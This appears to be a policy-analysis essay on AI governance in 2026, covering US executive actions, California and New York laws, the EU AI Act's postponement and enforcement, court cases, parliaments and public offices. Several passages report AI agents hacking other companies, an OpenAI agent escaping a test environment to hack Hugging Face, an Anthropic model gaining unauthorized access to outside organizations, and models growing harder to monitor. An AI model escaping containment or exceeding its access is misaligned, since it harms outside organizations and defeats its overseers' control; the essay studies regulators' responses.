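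By September, public concern had shifted from people misusing models to models acting on their own, after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked other companies' systems. In a poll that month, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). On September 29, Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The six companies promised internal controls, independent auditors and board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and Amodei called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of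 accelerating ambition*.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when each company agreed to set up an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by December 31, with deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the companies face no penalty for missing these deadlines. Because each company hires its own auditor, the auditor may also hesitate to report bad news for fear of losing a client. Auditors could still be useful if the companies had to publish the audit findings or if a regulator could act on them.

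### Conversion, layering and drift

Most of the federal steps fit one of the modes of gradual change.

| Step in 2026 | Mode | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain designation | Conversion | Hegseth applied a law about sabotage to limits that a company had stated openly. |
| Executive order of June 2 | Layering | Trump added a voluntary review and left existing law in place. |
| Letter of June 12 | Conversion | Commerce applied rules about transferring technology to the use of a model. |
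| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Layering, through informal practice | OpenAI waited for an approval that no published rule required. |
| Unpublished framework | Layering | Agencies filled in the details of the voluntary review. |
| September accord and its deadlines | Layering | Companies accepted commitments on top of their legal duties. |

GPT-5.6 is the hardest case to classify. Critics, including the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), argue that officials now approve releases through a review that is voluntary in name only. If they are right, the administration began making its voluntary review mandatory in practice before it had finished designing it.

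The June 12 letter became necessary because export law had drifted, meaning that its text stayed the same but covered less and less of what worried officials. The law assumes that someone abroad gains a capability when a product, a document or a piece of code reaches them. Cloud services broke that link, and Reddie observes that access to a capability now crosses borders while the technology stays at home. In January the House passed a bill to fix this, but it had not become law when Commerce acted in June, so officials stretched the old rule to cover the gap.

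This differs from the drift that Hacker found in American social policy, where opponents could let a program weaken by blocking updates to it. With export controls, the executive could act without an update. Drift in one law may therefore lead to conversion when officials have enough discretion and a strong reason to hurry.

### Why Congress's vetoes did not stop it

Either chamber of Congress can block a bill, and the president can veto it. When vetoes are this strong, Mahoney and Thelen predict layering or drift, while Hacker predicts conversion if officials also have wide discretion. The June 12 letter therefore seems to support Hacker's prediction, as the example of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission did.

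Mahoney and Thelen's scheme can still explain the letter if vetoes are judged by who could block that particular decision. An "is informed" letter doesn't need a vote in Congress, and a company can sue only after the letter has taken effect. Judges also tend to defer on national security, and the Washington court said it owed the Pentagon "more deference" for that reason. Lutnick therefore faced weak vetoes and had wide discretion when he decided, which are the conditions under which Mahoney and Thelen expect conversion.

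This defense was hard to apply to the employment commission, but here the necessary information was public. Anyone who listed the Commerce Department's powers in May 2026 could have seen that it could impose a license requirement by letter. It would have been much harder to guess that officials would use this power on a chatbot. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, writes that the White House had not previously considered export controls for this purpose and that the industry could not reasonably have expected them.

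Comparing the steps gives some further support to both theories' emphasis on discretion. In the same months and with the same few companies, the administration used compulsion over procurement and exports, where existing statutes gave it wide discretion. It settled for a voluntary scheme for reviewing new models before release, and the June 2 order named no such statute for that review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers stay out.

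Neither theory mentions that officials who can choose among several old statutes need only one to survive in court. The two court cases show this: Lin struck down Hegseth's designation under one law, but Hegseth kept his designation under another. If a court blocks officials from using one old power, they may therefore look for another.

Conversion also worked because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled and could switch them off. A company that publishes a model's weights can't take back copies people have already downloaded, so a letter of this kind would achieve little. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow legal path to regulating models with published weights.

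### Fast action without published standards

The June letter can be read as a success. Officials heard of a possible danger, acted before they had established all the facts, and lifted the last restrictions after 18 days. Amodei had argued that same month that the government should be able to block a model that outside testers found unacceptably dangerous. The Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

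But the government acted quickly partly because it skipped steps that let others check its decisions. It published neither the letter nor its reasons, and the public learned the legal basis when Bloomberg printed the letter four days later. According to the Cato Institute, the government relied on verbal evidence, and no one reported an expert-led evaluation. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Anthropic regained its customers by negotiating with the officials who had cut them off, while fighting the same administration over the Pentagon contract.

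The courts were slow by comparison. Lin's judgment came almost six months after Hegseth's formal determination, and the appeals court's came a month later. A restriction that lasts 18 days can easily end before a judge rules on it. Short restrictions limit the harm from a single mistake, but officials could use a series of them to influence releases without ever having to defend one in court.

Whether American institutions bent or broke here depends on the function. The government could still halt a product it considered dangerous, and it extended that power to a new kind of product. People became less able to know what the government requires of them and to challenge it when it is wrong, but they did not lose that ability entirely, since Anthropic won one of its cases and kept operating throughout.

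The risk grows if informal approval becomes permanent. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which a president gives one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, but without published criteria, outsiders would struggle to tell favoritism from caution. In 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a political committee aligned with Trump. The public cannot check whether such gifts affect which models get approved.

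Congress could restore the checks while keeping most of the speed. In the Center for American Progress article, Adam Conner calls on Congress to give presidents a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Such a law could, for example, let officials act immediately but require them to publish their reasons within 30 days. Commerce's restrictions on Anthropic would have been lifted well before that deadline.

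### State laws and the new Congress

Two states had already written public rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and protect employees who report dangers. Violations can cost up to $1 million each. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

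Both states added these duties to existing law, an example of layering. Their laws have the published standards and penalties that the federal measures lack, but neither requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. Federal officials have shown that they can stop a release, but they haven't said what would lead them to do it.

SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations could become outdated, since the cost of that much computing keeps falling. California's legislators anticipated this and told a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. The legislature would still have to pass any changes.

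The Trump administration wants federal law to override, or pre-empt, many state AI laws, but Congress has so far been an obstacle. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that directed his advisers to work with Congress on a "uniform Federal policy framework" that would pre-empt state laws. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) reports that the final order limited this request in ways a leaked draft had not. Charlie Bullock (2025), a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, nevertheless found the two versions virtually identical in substance.

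An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump's order also told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, including by arguing that they unconstitutionally regulate trade between states. If that argument succeeded, judges would be applying the Constitution's commerce clause in yet another way. The same vetoes that keep Congress from passing a national AI law have protected the state laws, and the administration has again looked for an old power it can use to get around those vetoes.

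In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and they take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) says that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, groups that favor AI safety did well, and strong legislation became much more likely.

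After the election, Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. A subpoena doesn't need his signature, so the new majority may obtain the secret framework before it passes any law, though the administration could resist in court. Congress also controls funding. The Congressional Research Service points out that the June order relies on existing appropriations, so lawmakers could try to make future funding conditional on published standards.

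Trump wants one national rule that would pre-empt state laws. He now needs Democratic votes to get it, and Democrats could demand compulsory testing in return. Large AI companies might support such testing because they cannot predict what officials will ask of them next. Similar uncertainty led employers to support workers' compensation. An OpenAI executive said in June that the company planned to push for mandatory evaluations. Just Security warns that making the current process compulsory could protect the largest companies from competitors, because they are helping to design it and would know best how to satisfy it.

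## The European Union: AI rules added to product-safety law and then postponed

In 2026, American officials stretched old statutes to cover advanced AI because Congress had not written a new one. The European Union (EU) did have a new law, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. But its largest group of duties, on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, still did not apply in December 2026, because the EU had postponed them six days before they were due to take effect.

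### Built on product safety

Since the 1980s the EU has regulated products such as toys, lifts and medical devices in much the same way. Lawmakers set general safety requirements. European standards bodies, where companies do much of the drafting, turn these into technical standards, and the law presumes that a manufacturer who follows the standards meets the requirements. Before selling a product, the manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment, a documented check against the requirements. For riskier products, an approved outside body must do this check. Once a product is on sale, national market surveillance authorities can test it and order a recall.

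The AI Act extends this system to software. A company that sells a program for sorting job applications will have to manage its risks, check its training data, keep records, allow for human oversight and assess whether it meets the Act's requirements before the first sale. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the company does that assessment itself. The list also includes exam scoring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, according to *AI Act*, an online overview by the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Act bans some uses outright, such as social scoring. It sets milder duties for some lower-risk uses, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, and none for most AI systems.

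AI can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product the EU already regulates. The maker of a surgical robot, for instance, would add the AI checks to the assessment the robot already has to pass.

Justo-Hanani studied the reform while the Act was still a proposal. *The politics of Artificial Intelligence regulation and governance reform* tests three explanations for the EU's incremental approach: global economic competition, the EU's institutional structure, and the preferences of political and economic actors within it. It finds that all three mattered, so it is hard to say which would have had to change to produce a different outcome. The institutional explanation fits the product-safety design especially well, because the EU has no general power to regulate AI but can harmonize the rules for products sold across its single market.

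The outcome also fits Mahoney and Thelen's scheme better than Hacker's. Only the Commission can propose an EU law, and both the European Parliament and a large majority of governments must accept it. Officials had little room to stretch the existing product rules to cover software. When vetoes are strong and officials have little discretion, Mahoney and Thelen predict layering, while Hacker predicts drift. Hacker's defenders could reply that the vetoes were not so strong, since no single government could block the Act.

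### General-purpose models

Product-safety law starts from what a product is for. A model that can write poems, screen job applicants and find software flaws has no single purpose, and the Commission's April 2021 proposal had no separate rules for such models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Csernatoni (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, credits systems like it with making AI a present-day reality rather than a future prospect.

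A week later, EU governments adopted a negotiating position that covered general-purpose AI but left the details for later. In June 2023, Parliament asked for duties to be written into the Act itself. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules that autumn, but negotiators reached a deal in December. Europe's main rules for the most capable models took about a year to agree because lawmakers could add them to a bill they were already considering.

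Under these rules, developers must document their general-purpose models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, including testing and securing the models and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

That threshold could become outdated, as California's could, but the Commission can amend it without a new law. The amendment takes effect unless Parliament or the governments object within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months.

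### Nine years from proposal to last deadline

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 21, 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act. |
| August 1, 2024 | The Act enters into force. |
| February 2, 2025 | The first eight bans apply. |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply. |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's AI Office can enforce those duties, and most transparency rules apply. |
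| December 2, 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, applies. |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses apply (originally August 2, 2026). |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products apply (originally August 2, 2027). |
| August 2, 2030 | High-risk systems for public authorities that were already on the market have to comply. |

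The Commission proposed the Act in 2021. Someone rejected by hiring software that year would have waited more than six and a half years for the Act's main protections. Data-protection and discrimination law offered some protection throughout, but the Commission had proposed the Act because it thought those laws were not enough.

### The amendment of 2026

The product-safety system depends on standards, and the standards for AI were late. The Commission had asked for them in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. Without them, companies would have had to comply with the rules but would have had no agreed way to show that they had. Many national governments were also late in setting up the authorities that would supervise compliance. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law, gives both delays as reasons for the postponement.

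The Commission proposed the amendment on November 19, 2025, and Parliament adopted changes to it on March 26 (European Parliament 2026). Negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April but disagreed about how the Act should treat products that already had their own safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Parliament approved the final text on June 16 and the member governments on June 29. It entered into force on July 27 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, a little over eight months after the proposal, compared with more than three years for the original Act.

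Lawmakers loosened several duties as well as postponing deadlines. Companies now only have to take measures that support their staff's knowledge of AI, rather than ensure that staff know enough. Lawmakers also removed industrial machinery from the Act's main high-risk system. The Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028, so that older product-safety law will absorb part of the AI Act's role.

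The same amendment tightened other rules. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that the new ban on sexual images came from Parliament, not the Commission's proposal. The ban covers purpose-built "nudification" apps, as well as other AI systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and whose providers have not taken reasonable precautions.

Parliament and the governments also rejected some of the relief the Commission proposed. According to the law firm Cooley, the Commission wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems they had themselves judged exempt from the high-risk rules. Lawmakers kept the requirement but simplified the form. They also restored a stricter test for using sensitive personal data to look for bias.

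### Correction or delay

The amendment can be read as the EU correcting its own law. Officials found a specific fault, and lawmakers changed the timetable before companies had to comply without standards, while keeping the Act's structure. The new ban also suggests that the EU can add rules quickly as well as postpone them. Parliament added the ban to a proposal that lacked it, and the ban began to apply about a year after the proposal appeared.

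That ban was an easy case, however, because it was narrow, few people would defend the practice in public, and it was part of a bill that lawmakers were under pressure to pass by August. Its quick adoption does not show that the EU could add a costly duty for large AI companies as quickly.

The deadline also reversed the usual effect of veto points. In Hacker's American examples, opponents of a program only had to block updates to it. The AI Act's duties would have started automatically, so companies that wanted relief needed a new law, which anyone with a veto could have blocked. Nobody did, so the postponement had broad support, which suggests that even many of the Act's backers thought it was not ready.

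Some critics say the amendment gave too little relief. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time. By contrast, Csernatoni (2025) had warned six months before the proposal that a turn toward deregulation risked weakening democratic oversight and hurting the EU's credibility as a rule-maker.

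The value of the extra time depends on how officials use it, and there are some signs that they are preparing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for assessing how high-risk systems affect people's rights. The consultation runs until January 2027, almost eleven months before the duty to make these assessments applies. The amendment also requires guidelines by August 2027 on fitting AI checks into existing product assessments, but it cannot make the standards bodies finish the standards. The Commission had proposed starting the duties once it judged the standards ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Lawmakers made those dates fixed instead. Companies can plan around fixed dates, but if the standards are late again, the EU will have to pass another amendment or enforce duties that companies cannot easily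 show they have met.

The delay will also have effects after it ends, because a high-risk system on the market before its deadline stays exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. A company that first sells a hiring program in November 2027 could keep selling identical copies for years without meeting the new duties. AI products usually change often, so many will lose this exemption quickly. Those that keep it are likely to be old systems that nobody is improving, and some of those may most need checking.

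Sixteen months is also a long time in AI. If the relevant measure of AI progress doubled every nine months, it would more than triple before the postponed duties began. Such growth matters less for hiring software than for the most capable models, because a rule that a person must be able to overrule the software's rejection of an applicant does not depend on how powerful the software is. The EU did not postpone its rules for the most capable models.

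### What the AI Office can demand

On August 2, 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request access to a model, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can be fined just for refusing to answer a request for information, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

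The amendment made the office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose makers also built the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT. National authorities still supervise these systems in some fields, such as policing, border control and finance. When the office fines the maker of one of the systems it supervises, it has to publish the decision and name the company, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. American companies had no comparable protection when officials restricted their models in June.

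The EU AI Office's first large case came before its powers took effect. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. In a second incident that summer, an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the broadcaster Euronews.

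The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on August 24, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents such developers and had found the office very cooperative until then. On September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could recall a model. The Commission had not publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents before (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Regnier also said that the Act was "fully enforced", although its duties for high-risk systems were still more than a year away.

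In October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by AI systems that had gone out of control. Bot Mutiny reports that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. By late November, according to Uuk, the Commission was also asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. As of early December, it had announced no fine, restriction or recall under these powers.

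A new regulator may reasonably spend a little over three months asking questions when its case has to hold up in court. That is slow compared with the pace of the technology and with the US Commerce Department, which imposed and lifted its restrictions on Anthropic within 18 days. Under the European procedure, though, companies at least know which law applies, and a judge can review the result.

### Tests that escape the laboratory

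The law may not cover these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act applies to models that escape from testing, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree.

Both sides can cite the Act's text. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but it also requires developers of models with systemic risk to reduce dangers that may arise from development. The exemption would be harder to claim for a model that was already on sale, even if the company was testing it internally. Stan identifies one of the two OpenAI models involved as Sol, the company's flagship.

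This uncertainty comes from the product-safety system. A toaster under test in a factory rarely endangers anyone outside the building, so the law could safely start to apply when the toaster went on sale, but an AI agent under test can reach computers on another continent. Layering let the EU legislate sooner by borrowing a system that companies and officials already knew, but it also carried over the assumption that danger starts when a product goes on sale. If the Court of Justice accepted the narrow reading, the AI Office would need either another amendment or a different legal power to deal with an AI system that escaped during testing.

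### Thirty-six people

Stan reports that the AI Office's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, though the office as a whole is larger. A small team can send out questions and read the answers, but checking whether the answers are true takes many more people. In November, Anthropic moved nearly three times as many employees to safety work as the EU had in its evaluation unit.

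Ordinary market surveillance authorities can also be small, because an inspector can buy a toaster in a shop and send it to a laboratory. The AI Office can test a released model in a similar way, but it depends on the company for access to unreleased models, records of how a model was trained and an honest account of what went wrong in a test. It has considerable legal power to demand these things, but it is less clear whether it would notice if something were missing.

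An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarizes, focuses on this weakness. Its signatories include three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The newsletter's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for stricter AI safety rules.

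These demands are compatible with most of Raposo's criticism. She objects to the burden on high-risk systems such as hiring software, while the letter is about a handful of companies that build the most capable models. The EU could simplify the rules for high-risk systems and spend more on enforcing the rules for the most capable models, and the 2026 amendment moved slightly in that direction.

The amendment calls on the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent, technically expert staff, but it does not supply the money. The request is in the preamble, which creates no duty, and it leaves funding to the normal budget procedure and the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. The Commission could move existing staff sooner.

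## Courts, parliaments, taxes and unemployment insurance

The EU and some American states have written new rules for AI, but most of the institutions that have to deal with it are much older. A judge has to decide a copyright claim against an AI company even if the legislature has never passed an AI law. American unemployment offices still apply a basic test that legislators wrote in the 1930s with people who had lost their jobs in the Depression in mind.

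### Old doctrines in new cases

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database that adds short summaries of points of law, called headnotes, to court opinions. The start-up ROSS Intelligence used thousands of these headnotes to train a rival search engine. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*, Thomson Reuters had refused ROSS a license, and ROSS got around this through another company, LegalEase. Thomson Reuters sued in May 2020, a month before OpenAI first offered its GPT-3 model to developers.

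The main dispute was over fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. In September 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas decided that a jury should settle it, but he postponed the trial two days before it was due. In February 2025 he reversed himself on nearly every issue, holding that copyright protected at least 2,243 of the copied headnotes and that ROSS had not made fair use of them. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld his decision. It was the first US appeals court to rule on AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

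At the hearing, the judges asked the same questions about AI that courts have long asked about other new technologies. They wanted to know what ROSS had copied, why, and whether its product competed with the original, according to Law360's *4 Key Takeaways From 3rd Circ. Arguments Over AI Training*. In its ruling, the court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* reports.

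So judges could apply an old doctrine to AI without waiting for Congress, but they took more than six years. ROSS had closed its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit. Its tool only pointed users to existing opinions, so the ruling doesn't settle whether companies may train chatbots on books and newspapers. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) reports that two California judges found in June 2025 that AI companies' copying was fair use, though one added that such copying will often be illegal.

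Courts can also make mistakes when they apply old doctrine quickly. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the principle that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways. If so, the law of AI training now starts from a mistake about headnotes, and correcting it would take another appeal or a statute.

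Courts have applied product liability law to chatbots in much the same way. This law makes companies pay when their defective products injure people, and California's highest court set out its modern form in a 1963 case about a power tool. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, after her fourteen-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case on that ground and let Garcia argue that the app was defectively designed. Another family brought similar claims against OpenAI that August.

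Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026. A settlement can help a family much sooner than a trial and appeal, but it does not bind other courts, so the next family has to argue the same points again. Companies that expect to lose on appeal have good reason to settle, which can leave a legal question unresolved for years.

### False citations

Judges reacted faster to lawyers who cited cases that AI had invented. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief written with ChatGPT. The judge relied on an existing rule that required lawyers to check their legal claims before signing. The federal appeals court in New Orleans proposed a special rule for AI later that year but dropped it in 2024 after lawyers objected that existing duties were enough.

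Fines did not stop the problem. By the end of 2025, researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions about invented citations and other AI errors listed hundreds of cases worldwide. The true number must be higher, because the database includes only errors that somebody noticed and a judge wrote about. AI-assisted filings as a whole are even harder to count, since an accurate one leaves no trace of how its author wrote it.

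Some judges responded with heavier penalties. In July 2025, a judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case and referred them to the state bar, reasoning that fines did not deter lawyers enough. In Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause*, a law firm advises litigants in one Virginia federal court to expect sanctions for "ghost citations". Misuse of AI tools was also among the most discussed topics at a major meeting of judiciary leaders, according to Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight*.

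Judges have made the same mistake. In 2025 two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew orders that contained serious errors and later told a senator that their staff had used AI. Lawyers in the two cases had spotted the errors. Lawyers catch such errors because each side has a reason to read the other's filings and the judge's orders closely. This works much less well when one side cannot afford a lawyer.

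Courts are also looking for safer ways to use AI themselves. Daniel Ho and Martin (2026) argue in *An AI Playground for the Courts* that judges have only unsatisfactory options, and propose a secure system, run by the judiciary, for testing the most capable models. On November 24 the Illinois Supreme Court (2026) announced a permanent 18-member committee to study AI in the state's courts and recommend safeguards. The committee followed a temporary task force, so Illinois is adding to its existing court administration in stages.

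### The evidence rule that stalled

Federal judges have been much slower to write general rules. A committee of judges and lawyers spent three years studying whether the rules of evidence can handle AI. It found a gap in the rule that makes judges check whether an expert witness's methods are reliable. A police technician might run a facial recognition program and report a match without knowing how the program works. The technician wouldn't be testifying as an expert, so it is unclear whether the reliability test would apply.

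The committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap by applying the expert standard to the program's output. It published the draft in August 2025 and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association thought a rule was needed because parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Some other commenters saw no problem yet. The Washington Legal Foundation argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the draft would probably encourage the unreliable evidence the committee wanted to prevent.

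In its May 2026 report, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) presented a new version of the rule that would normally require an expert after all, but it decided not to publish it for comment until it had heard from specialists in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no form of the rule could take effect for more than three years. Officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

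There is a fair case for waiting. Most commenters thought the original phrase "machine-generated" covered too much. The new draft refers to "artificial intelligence" but uses a 2020 statute's definition, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions for goals people set. A lawyer could argue that this covers an ordinary forecasting program. A bad definition in a national rule would be hard to remove and would affect more cases than a judge's mistake about one program.

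The committee has instead drafted a rule on deepfakes (realistic fabricated recordings or images) to keep in reserve. A party that calls a recording fake would first have to produce some evidence of fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the recording was more likely than not genuine, a higher standard than usual. The committee sees no need to adopt the rule yet, partly because few courts have had to deal with the problem. In a survey by the judiciary's research agency, only 15 judges reported a deepfake issue, out of nearly 1,000 surveyed according to *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026).

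That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a judge who accepted a convincing fake would not have reported it. The old accident law similarly hid injuries from American legislators. The committee also hopes that having a draft ready will let it act "without delay". But preparing the draft early would save little more than the drafting time, because the draft would still have to go through public comment, several layers of judicial approval and a review period in Congress.

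Until then, judges can exclude unreliable AI evidence under their existing powers, but they may disagree about what to exclude. This uncertainty favors the party, often the prosecution in a criminal trial, that wants to use AI output without paying for an expert or exposing one to cross-examination.

### Parliaments and shadow AI

Parliaments started using AI before most of them had agreed on rules for it. In preliminary figures from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, a worldwide organization of national parliaments, 88% of parliaments reported using AI. Rey (2026) reports in *From Shadow to Institutional AI* that officials from 23 parliaments discussed the gap between use and rules at a meeting in Rome. A report on the meeting described the use of unapproved tools by members and staff, known as "shadow AI", as a sign that official tools don't meet their needs.

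The 88% figure does not measure how much parliaments rely on AI, or how much of the use is unsanctioned. A chamber that only transcribes speeches with AI may count the same as one whose staff draft amendments with it. Unsanctioned use is a problem even if it is rare, because a public chatbot has no access to a committee's internal records and other people may not know that someone used it to help write a memo.

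Parliaments have tried several remedies. Chile's Chamber of Deputies requires a color-coded label on every institutional document to show how much AI was involved. It also bars anyone from citing a fully automated document as an official source, even if it is accurate. Mauritius wrote its rules before building an AI system that works from the parliament's own data.

Mark Egge, who spoke at a conference of American state legislatures, thinks requiring human review of everything is becoming outdated and that review should depend on the stakes. Rey reads this as allowing review to shrink each year as AI systems build a good record. The POPVOX Foundation, which publishes Rey's newsletter, instead wants to permanently reserve some functions for people, including voting, signing and authenticating the official record.

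A permanent list of tasks reserved for humans would be harder to erode than a standard that officials reconsider every year. But it would do more to ensure that people perform those tasks than that they exercise their own judgment. Members of parliament could cast every vote themselves after reading only AI summaries they had no time to check, and the official record would look the same as it does now.

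### Overloaded public offices

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes a "congested bureaucracy", in which AI-written comments, appeals and complaints arrive faster than officials can deal with them. Writing an objection used to take enough effort to keep the number manageable. Many offices are legally required to process whatever they receive. Each group has reason to send more so that officials notice it, but if every group does, everyone waits longer.

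Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' main example, which did not involve AI, is Maricopa County, Arizona. After the 2020 election, activists sent the county so many requests for public records that it had to move staff away from running elections. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million public comments on a 2017 internet regulation were fake, including 7.7 million that a 19-year-old student had submitted with simple software. In 2019 another student, Max Weiss, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health program for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of all the comments received, and people who tried to tell them from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss told the agency what he had done and withdrew the comments.

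The internet regulator still finished its work after the 2017 flood, partly because an American agency has to answer significant arguments rather than count votes. Officials can answer a million copies of one letter with one paragraph. AI weakens this defense by giving each letter a different argument. Officials can also use AI to sort the letters, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that the sorting system then determines who gets heard, and its errors may exclude some groups more than others.

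An overwhelmed office may also introduce fees or complicated forms. These would reduce the number of submissions, but they would also keep out people with little money or time, including some who had only just managed to write a proper appeal with AI's help. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues prefer to change how offices consult the public. Officials could choose a panel of citizens by lot, or ask people to vote on short statements instead of sending essays. Voting on statements would require a reliable way to check that each participant is a real person.

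Outside experiments, there is little measured evidence so far of AI swamping a public office. The mechanism is plausible, and the 2017 case shows the scale one person could reach with much cruder tools, though not how often people will try.

### People who were never hired

Unemployment insurance was designed mainly for people who are laid off. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor research group, and RAISE US, an organization that former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. The report estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than pre-pandemic growth would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to employers not hiring people rather than to layoffs.

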